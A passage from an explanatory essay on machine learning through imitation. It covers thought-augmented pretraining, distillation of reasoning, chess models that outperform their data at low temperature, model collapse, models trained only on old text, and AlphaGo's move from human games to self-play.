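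The trained model did better on two tests it had not practised for. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, its accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. These gains came from training on technical web pages, while training on more general web text raised accuracy only to 8.1% and 42.6%. The gains were larger when the model used longer thoughts.

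The thoughts made little difference to the average token and helped mostly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. One web page included a question about what magnesium and nitrogen produce. In its thought, the model wrote the start of the chemical equation, which helped it predict that the answer would begin with heating the metal. But another useful thought nearly paraphrased the words that came next. The reward depends only on whether a thought helps prediction, so the thought doesn't have to resemble what the writer was thinking.

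Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from writing out thoughts, since its probabilities would already take every possible line of thought into account. Real models gain because they do a fixed amount of computation per token, and writing out steps lets them do more. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model writes many tokens for each one it reads. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to reduce this by moving gradually from easier to harder forms of the task, then using reinforcement learning to get the same benefit from ordinary prediction with no written thoughts.

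Later methods differ mainly in the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons, guesses the next token, and earns a reward only if the guess is right. This has the weakness of the kettle example, where a reward for matching the writer teaches a model always to say "stove". Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid it by rewarding a thought according to how much it changes the probability of the real token:

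reward = ln p(token | text, thought) − ln p(token | text)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think first. If a thought raises the real token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so a thought that leads the model to predict the true 70/30 split gets a higher average reward than one that makes it certain of "stove".

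Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Its average score on a set of maths and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After both versions had the same further training in reasoning, the first scored 42.5% and the second 39.9%. The method's lead shrank from about 5 points to under 3, so the later training seems to supply part of what the method adds.

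### Writing the missing thoughts into the text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They add the missing thoughts to the text before training, instead of having the model think while it learns. They split maths web pages into passages of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might connect each passage to the text before it. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, on the passages and thoughts together.

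All the versions in this table trained on 8 billion tokens in total. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the 480 million tokens | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
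| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The inferred thoughts improved the model more than over 16 times as much original text did. The GSM8K score dropped to 20.2% when the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages instead of placing each one before the passage it explained.

GPT-4o-mini is much more capable than TinyLlama, so some of the gain must come from copying a better model. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could improve on thoughts it wrote itself. It wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage, and the software chose one at random, with chances in proportion to

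w(z) = p(z) · p(text | z) / q(z | text)

where q is the probability that the model would write that thought after seeing the passage. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible in advance and make the passage likely, and corrects for thoughts that the model tends to write anyway. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones, and repeated this. MATH scores improved for three rounds before levelling off, though GSM8K scores fell over the rounds in one kind of test.

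The model still needed GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for the first 240 million tokens. Generating more candidate thoughts also can't overcome the limit on what can be inferred from text, because it brings the choice closer to what is probable under the model, which may not be what the writer thought. A model that explains a text afterwards may produce only a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

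Several groups have since tried this on a larger scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, trained two models with 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The one trained on ordinary text scored 19.2% on GSM8K, and the one trained on documents followed by a simulated expert's thoughts about them scored 50.1%. A Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many, scored 47.0%. However, the model that wrote the thoughts had itself learned from far more than 100 billion tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that inserted thoughts made documents easier to predict, and raises the same worry that some of the benefit is distillation from a stronger model.

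Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, combined the two approaches at Meta. A larger model inserted thoughts into web text, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate them. Llama then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and received a reward when a language model judged the continuation close enough to the real one. Its average score on five reasoning tests rose from 4.8% to 33.9%, compared with 10.0% after training on a similar amount of plain web text.

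Part of that rise probably came from learning how to set out an answer. Llama-3-8B scored 1.2% on GSM8K before the added training in this study, whereas a closely related Llama model scored 47.0% when Wang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt. When Tan and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well, four of the five scores moved by less than 2 points. The fifth, on difficult science questions, rose from 38.8% to 42.5%. Imitating the inserted thoughts without the reinforcement stage made Qwen much worse, lowering its GSM8K score from 90.7% to 63.9%.

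*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective method. It finds sentences that are hard to predict, then has a model discard those that nobody could infer from the preceding text, such as sentences that introduce an arbitrary name or date. For each remaining sentence, the model writes several notes connecting it to the text before it, throws out any that give away the sentence, and rewrites the others piece by piece to make the real text easier to predict. The method then drops notes that don't help. This expanded the corpus from 23 billion tokens to 42 billion. A model with 680 million weights gained up to 2.07 percentage points on several tests over one trained on the original text, a modest improvement for nearly doubling the corpus.

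### Copying a stronger model's answers

Researchers have also tested how much ability transfers when a model copies finished answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights to give the same replies, using up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared replies to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best copy's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better.

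Results were very different on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time. After the most training, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second reply from ChatGPT (83%).

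Copying worked better on a narrower task, where training the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT examples of questions in the style of Natural Questions raised its score from 20% to 27%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which uses about a thousand times more data, and that developers would gain more by improving base models than by copying more.

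### Copying written-out reasoning

Imitation seems to work much better when the copied text includes the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason partly by reward, writes long chains of thought before it answers. Wang and colleagues report scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The standard chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.1%, and a version trained on 350,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 50.5%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

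An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most 10 bits. A written solution gives the learner something to copy at every step, like the 20-step demonstration described earlier. A question about who sang a song has no such steps, so a learner either knows the name or doesn't. This may explain part of the difference between the two results, since Gudibande and colleagues tested factual knowledge as well as coding and problem solving.

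The comparison has other weaknesses. The reasoning examples totaled about 2 billion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used, and the starting models were two years newer. Wang and colleagues' comparison also lacks a Qwen model trained on the same problems with only the answers. Ruan and colleagues' table comes closer to a fair test, because GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the same web pages with and without reasoning steps. Including the steps raised the MATH score from 11.1% to 19.4%.

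A model must already be capable to learn well from even good reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues gave the same 350,000 examples to their model pretrained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and it scored 1.0% on AIME. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* therefore still seems right about base models, although its negative conclusion about imitation does not apply to written-out reasoning.

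### Recording people at work

Developers can ask people to write down their reasoning steps. In 2021, OpenAI paid people to write roughly 8,500 math problems with worked solutions for its GSM8K dataset. Zelikman and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which a model learned from human explanations to write its own before answering commonsense questions. It did better than a model that learned only the answers.

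They also note that written explanations are expensive, depend in quality on the people who write them, and offer no clear way to solve problems too hard for those people. An expert who writes up a solution after finding it may leave out the failed attempts, as scientists do in papers. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests recording people as they think aloud instead.

Recordings of computer use capture steps that people wouldn't think to explain. Mind2Web, a dataset that researchers at Ohio State University released in 2023, contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, with the clicks and typing that people used to complete them. A similar recording of office work could show which file an accountant opens first and which figure she checks twice, but not why she distrusts that figure or what a colleague told her about it on the phone.

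But a recording can make the reason easier to infer. If someone works out 15 × 16 in a spreadsheet and types 150 and then 90 along the way, they almost certainly split 16 into 10 and 6. Methods such as Ruan and colleagues' could then infer unstated reasons from more evidence than the finished document provides.

### Experimental choices and brain scans

Psychologists have recorded human decisions for decades, and the Centaur model uses this record as training data. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues put 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each choice (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than psychologists' specialised models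 did. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment it had not been trained on.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it thinks like a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University removed the task descriptions or replaced them with misleading instructions, and on some tasks Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Different processes can produce the same choices, so accurate prediction is weak evidence about which process people use.

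Brain recordings might capture more of the thinking process than text does. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which signals from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) improved a language model's reasoning, but one result is not enough to show that brain scans are a useful training signal. fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which take several seconds to follow brain activity, so a scan would probably blur together mental steps as quick as computing 15 × 10 and then 15 × 6.

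## When a copy outperforms the people it was copied from

Even a complete record of people's thinking would only give a model better material to copy, but a model that copies people can sometimes outperform them. In their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that imitation learning is not generally meant to beat the demonstrator, but they mention exceptions. People can sometimes get a language model to beat its sources without extra training, by changing how a program chooses from the model's probabilities.

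### What counts as outperforming the source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define the idea precisely. Suppose there are *k* people, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that person *i* does *y* in situation *x*. Each response earns a reward, such as 1 for the best chess move and 0 for any other, and R(f) is the average reward over a set of test situations. A model f̂ outperforms its sources if

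R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

so it has to beat the best of them, and beating the average person is not enough.

Exact imitation never achieves this. If a randomly chosen person responds to each situation in the training data, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy loss is the average of everyone's probabilities. Its reward is then the average of their rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If one player finds the best move 30% of the time and another 50%, a model that copies both exactly and in equal proportion finds it 40% of the time. More data or a larger model would not raise that rate.

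The proof assumes that people are matched to situations at random, but writers mostly choose subjects they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On an exam with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 50%. But if the doctor wrote all the medical text and the lawyer all the legal text, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 90%. This is probably a large part of why chatbots can answer questions on more subjects than any one author can. Zhang and colleagues accept that exact imitation might outperform the people it copies when the matching isn't random, and leave the analysis to future work.

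### Choosing the likeliest option

Temperature gives a copy another way to win. A program that samples from a model at temperature τ usually replaces each probability p(y) with

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest option gets all the probability.

Suppose a chess position allows seven moves, and 40% of players find the best one while the rest split evenly among the other six. In a different position, 45% find the best move and the other 55% all make the same mistake. The table shows how often a copy plays the best move.

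| Temperature | 40% find it, the rest scatter | 45% find it, 55% share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, although the winning option needs only the most votes, not a majority. Sampling this way removes mistakes that differ from person to person but reinforces the ones people share.

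In a single position, the copy can at best tie with the players who found the best move. It gets ahead over many positions if different players make mistakes in different ones. If every player finds the best move in 40% of positions, and the mistakes always scatter as in the first example, the lowest-temperature copy finds it in 100%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy beats its best source at some range of low temperatures if and only if it does so when it always chooses the most likely option. They give two cases where this happens. In the first, the data comes from one person who responds perfectly except for random slips, so a copy of a single person can outperform that person. In the second, each person is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of the areas. The guesses are spread over many answers, so the informed answer is the most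 common.

### A chess model that learned from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess in 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million weights on each. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its settings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

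At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper also gives about 1450 for the model with the 1000 cap. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95% against them. The model with a cap of 1500 did not improve on its data.

The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model with the lowest cap, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment, and that the vote removes blunders that differ from player to player.

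Their explanation for the third model is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a careless 2000-rated one. They support this with the finding that players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose, but they measured this only in common positions, which are rare in the middle of a game.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a model of this size playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training the same model on games between stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

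Lower temperatures also improved how well several language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion weights, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Zhang and colleagues say their results show a model removing errors and provide no evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Giving skilled people more weight

A vote counts everyone equally, but a learner may be able to work out whose choices to trust. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), the learner knows only which demonstrator did what. The method assumes that in situation *s*, demonstrator *i* takes action *a* with probability

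πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n

where π* is the best policy, *n* is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the demonstrator's skill in that situation, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the policy and the skill estimates together until they best account for the demonstrations. Under this assumption, skilled people tend to agree with each other while unskilled people scatter, so patterns of agreement reveal who is skilled.

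This can overturn a shared mistake. Suppose 45 of 100 players find the best of seven moves and the other 55 all choose the same wrong one. Their play in other positions suggests that the 45 have a skill of 0.9 and the 55 have a skill of 0.2. A player with skill ρ is

(ρ + (1 − ρ)/7) / ((1 − ρ)/7)

times as likely to choose a move if it is the best one than if it isn't. That ratio is 64 for the stronger players and 2.75 for the weaker ones. Taking logarithms gives each stronger player a vote worth about 4.2 and each weaker player a vote worth about 1.0, so the minority wins by about 187 to 56. If the players who share the mistake are just as skilled as the others, the method can't correct it.

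Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which an agent had to unlock a door, cross a gap in a strip of lava, and reach a green square. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one part and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learned policy earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators followed the expert policy half the time in their weak parts, the learned policy earned 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90. The method helped most when the demonstrators' weaknesses were large and were in different parts of the task.

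The gains on data from people were smaller. Across several sets of human demonstrations of a robot arm placing a nut on a rod, the method succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a standard form of imitation. It also ranked five groups of players in the right order of strength from chess endgames, though the top two almost tied.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that the demonstrators seem to be pursuing, then trains a policy to earn it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say this can sometimes produce better results than the demonstrators achieved. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, which learns from sequences of actions labelled with how well they turned out. A user can then request a better result than any in the data.

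### Small errors in long tasks

The low-temperature explanation assumes that a model meets the same kinds of situations as the people it learned from. Over a long task, the model's mistakes can lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that, in the worst case, the total loss from a copy's mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

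Suppose a copy goes wrong with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first error everything else goes wrong too. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ εT²/2

where the sum runs from step 1 to step *T*, and the approximation holds while εT is small. If ε is 1%, the copy gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. A copy that recovered immediately from each error would get only 0.1 and 1 wrong.

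A model that learns to drive from careful drivers has few examples of how to correct itself when it drifts towards the edge of the road, because careful drivers seldom drift. Finished proofs also contain few corrections. This was probably less of a problem for the chess models, because games between weak players include many bad positions that the players had to play on from.

Low temperature helps if it makes slips rarer. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% would cut the wrong steps in the 100-step task from about 37 to about 5. But low temperature doesn't teach the model to recover from a slip.

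Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy for this in 2011. The learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those answers too. If the learner can learn to recover, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This requires an expert who can keep answering questions, which a fixed collection of text can't provide. In 2025, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still listed the general problem, known as covariate shift, among the field's longstanding challenges.

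### Who pays for discovery

Voting and skill estimates can only pick out answers that someone in the data has already found. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making anyone better off. Le (2026) explains Rogers' model and applies it to AI in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*

In the model, the best way to behave changes with probability *u* in each generation. Some people find out the current best behaviour for themselves at a cost *c*. They are always right, so they earn 1 − *c*. Others copy a random member of the previous generation for free, and are right only if that person was right and nothing has changed since. If a share *h* of people find out for themselves, the probability *a* that a copier is right settles at the value that satisfies

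a = (1 − u)[h + (1 − h)a]

Suppose *u* is 5% and *c* is 0.3. When everyone finds out for themselves, each earns 0.70. The first copier is right 95% of the time and earns 0.95, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Their accuracy falls until copying also earns 0.70, at which point the share who still find out for themselves is

h = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)) ≈ 12%

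The other 88% now copy and so avoid the effort of learning for themselves, yet the average payoff is the same as it was before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Human culture has made people better off, so real copying must differ from Rogers' model. One difference is that people can test a behaviour they copy and work out their own solution only if it fails, which can leave everyone better off.

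People also choose what to copy. In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues ran a computer tournament in which programs competed in a changing environment. Each program decided when its agents would try something new, observe another agent, or use a behaviour they already had. Programs that relied heavily on observation did remarkably well, even when observing took no less time than trying something new. Agents usually used the best behaviour they had found, so they filtered the options for anyone observing them. The winner almost always learned by observing and gave less weight to older information.

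Published text goes through a similar filter. A scientific paper is better to copy because it leaves out the failures, though this also makes it a poor record of the research.

### Learning from other models' output

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. Some of this is deliberate, as with the added reasoning that Ruan and colleagues tested, and some happens because machine-written text is now common on the web. When each model learns mostly from the previous one's output, rare knowledge disappears first, in a process researchers call model collapse.

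Le distinguishes two causes of the loss. Copies are imperfect, so knowledge disappears even if the world stays the same, and copies go out of date when the world changes. To measure the first effect, Le trained simple word-prediction models on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, with each new model learning from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. The table shows the share of rare words that survived 12 generations of this training.

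| Human text in each generation's training data | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

Keeping all the earlier training data as well prevented the loss entirely.

For the second cause, Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and trained a language model with 125 million weights on sentences about where they lived. Human-style text with up-to-date facts made up 30% of the training data in each generation, and the previous model wrote the rest. When nobody moved, models that kept training the same weights from one generation to the next gave the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between generations, those models gave the right city for 28% of people and a city they had left for 21%.

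Le also modelled people who ask a model instead of finding things out themselves, and whose writing then trains the next model. As in Rogers' paradox, the model's accuracy settles at 1 − *c*, and people are on average no better off than without it. Including model-written text in the training data makes this worse. With the numbers used above, if models write 60% of that data, the share of people who must keep finding things out rises from 12% to about 31%.

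The result changes if finding out is harder for some people than for others, because those who find it hardest then gain from asking. If checking an answer lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, the average payoff rises to 0.93, because people check first and do the full work only when the answer is wrong. Le derived these results from equations and simulations and hasn't tested them on real users.

The training experiments also show a drawback of majority voting. When Le trained each model on only the half of the previous model's output that the previous model rated most likely, 5% of rare words survived after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Favouring likely output can improve one model's answers, as low temperature did in chess, but it removes the unusual material that later models would need.

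Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models with 7 billion weights on their own output for ten generations. One measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30% of the text each generation didn't prevent the decline. Consistency held up only when a separate model scored the passages on tasks such as answering questions from them, and the researchers kept the best 70%. A useful filter therefore seems to need some test of quality other than how typical the text is. In Go and chess, the rules provide such a test by determining who won, which makes self-play possible.

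### Models that have read only old text

Another way to test whether imitation can lead to new knowledge is to train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. That knowledge would already include one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, which Einstein published in 1907.

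In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) uses the same discovery to argue that language models lack a way to form new explanatory hypotheses. Zahavy says they are increasingly good at formal proof and already good at finding patterns in data, but Einstein had too little observational data to find his theory that way. This is close to Medawar's point that a scientist may be unable to say where a hypothesis came from. Low temperature wouldn't help either, because it favors common answers, and in 1911 no writer had given the right one.

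*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Llama 3 used about 58 times as much text.

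Modern knowledge can still get into the training text. Most old text exists only on paper, and current AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, so talkie's developers used older transcription software. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can answer questions about events after its cut-off must have been trained on later text. The researchers also measure how improbable each event is under the model, and later events are generally more improbable.

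A model's surprise at a text is weaker evidence than it seems. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840, tests models on historical records from before and after that date. Records of later years were more surprising to models of older text, whether or not their training text ended in 1840. This was true even of a model whose training data included one of the test works.

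These tests check whether a model's knowledge stops where it should, which has to be settled before anyone can credit it with a discovery. The GPT-1900 project went further, according to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Its developer started with a model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, trained it further on physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning to get it to reason about experimental results that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, on the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version did better.

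The last stage rewarded the model for its reasoning, so this doesn't test imitation alone. Later knowledge may also have leaked in, since *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a card for a stricter version, says that the standard starting model had seen some text from after 1900. Even without a leak, whoever selected the three puzzles already knew which results would overturn the old physics, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work that out. A harder test would give the model all the experimental results of the period, including those that turned out to be errors, and let it decide which mattered.

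## Go and chess: human games used as a start, then dropped

The developer of GPT-1900 had to choose which experimental results the model should try to explain. No one has to make such a choice for a program that plays Go or chess, because the rules determine who won. Between 2016 and 2018, DeepMind moved from a Go program that began by copying human moves to programs that used no human games.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can examine every continuation. Chess programs had long judged positions with rules that strong players helped to write. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found such rules that worked for Go.

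### How AlphaGo used human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described DeepMind's first strong program, AlphaGo. Its training had three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the next move in 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves in positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best system from any other research group at the time.
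2. A copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the winner's moves more likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to estimate from a position who would win.

To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

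Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is how many simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with high P(a), but it shrinks each time the search tries them, so the search gradually shifts to moves with high Q(a). When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout to the end of the game. It then updates Q for the moves that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

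The human games were most useful for supplying P. When the researchers replaced the policy network with a much simpler one based on small patterns of stones, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077, which means the weaker version would win about 1% of games between the two. The search also worked better with the network that copied people than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network won when the two played each other. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, which a search can use, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

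Human games were much less useful for judging positions. The 160,000 games contain about 30 million positions but only 160,000 results, and a value network trained on them memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers instead generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which reduced the error on new games to 0.234, close to the training error of 0.226. The first AlphaGo therefore already depended on self-play to judge positions.

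AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) credit a move the program played in the second game against Lee with overturning hundreds of years of thinking about Go. Starting from human games evidently didn't confine it to human moves.

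### AlphaGo Zero's loop

DeepMind dropped the human games in 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that for some problems human knowledge costs too much, can't be trusted, or doesn't exist. The new program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it starts with random weights and repeats three steps:

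1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations to choose each move. The search has no quick playouts, so it relies on the network to evaluate new positions.
2. For each position, the program stores π, the share of simulations that went to each move. After the game it adds z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce

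(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p(a) is its probability for move *a*. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

The second term is a cross-entropy loss, as in language model pretraining, but the search takes the place of the human writer. AlphaGo Zero's network still learns by imitation, but it copies a stronger version of itself. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The positions after B look better during the search, so B gets 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations and A gets 320. Training then moves the network towards 75% for B and 20% for A. In similar positions, the next search starts with B and can use more simulations to look further ahead.

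Language models that train on their own output tend to get worse. AlphaGo Zero also trains on its own games, but avoids this because the rules of Go determine who won each one. At first, the network's estimates are noise, and only the results of finished games provide real information. As the network learns which positions tend to win, its estimates help the search find better moves, which the network then learns to copy. The developers also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55%.

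### What the two runs achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. In the ratings below, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

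| Program | Started from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, without search | No | 3,055 |

More than 2,000 of AlphaGo Zero's points came from searching during play.

The most useful comparison is AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs and playouts. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11. Master therefore far surpassed human players after starting from their games, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger still without human games. The match doesn't show how much of the gap came from the human games and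 how much from the hand-designed parts.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical to the one in the three-day run to predict moves in the KGS games. They tested both networks on professional games:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-play network beat it within 24 hours. Predicting people and playing well are different skills, as Barnett and Besiroglu assumed. The researchers write that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but by their own figures the self-play network was.

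The comparison is not entirely fair to human data. The KGS players were amateurs, and self-play produced about 30 times as many games as the first AlphaGo had from KGS. A human game record also contains only the move the player chose, while the search gives the network a weight for every move the search considered. A network trained to imitate millions of professional games might have done better, but nobody has that many.

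AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go through self-play. It found several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

### AlphaZero

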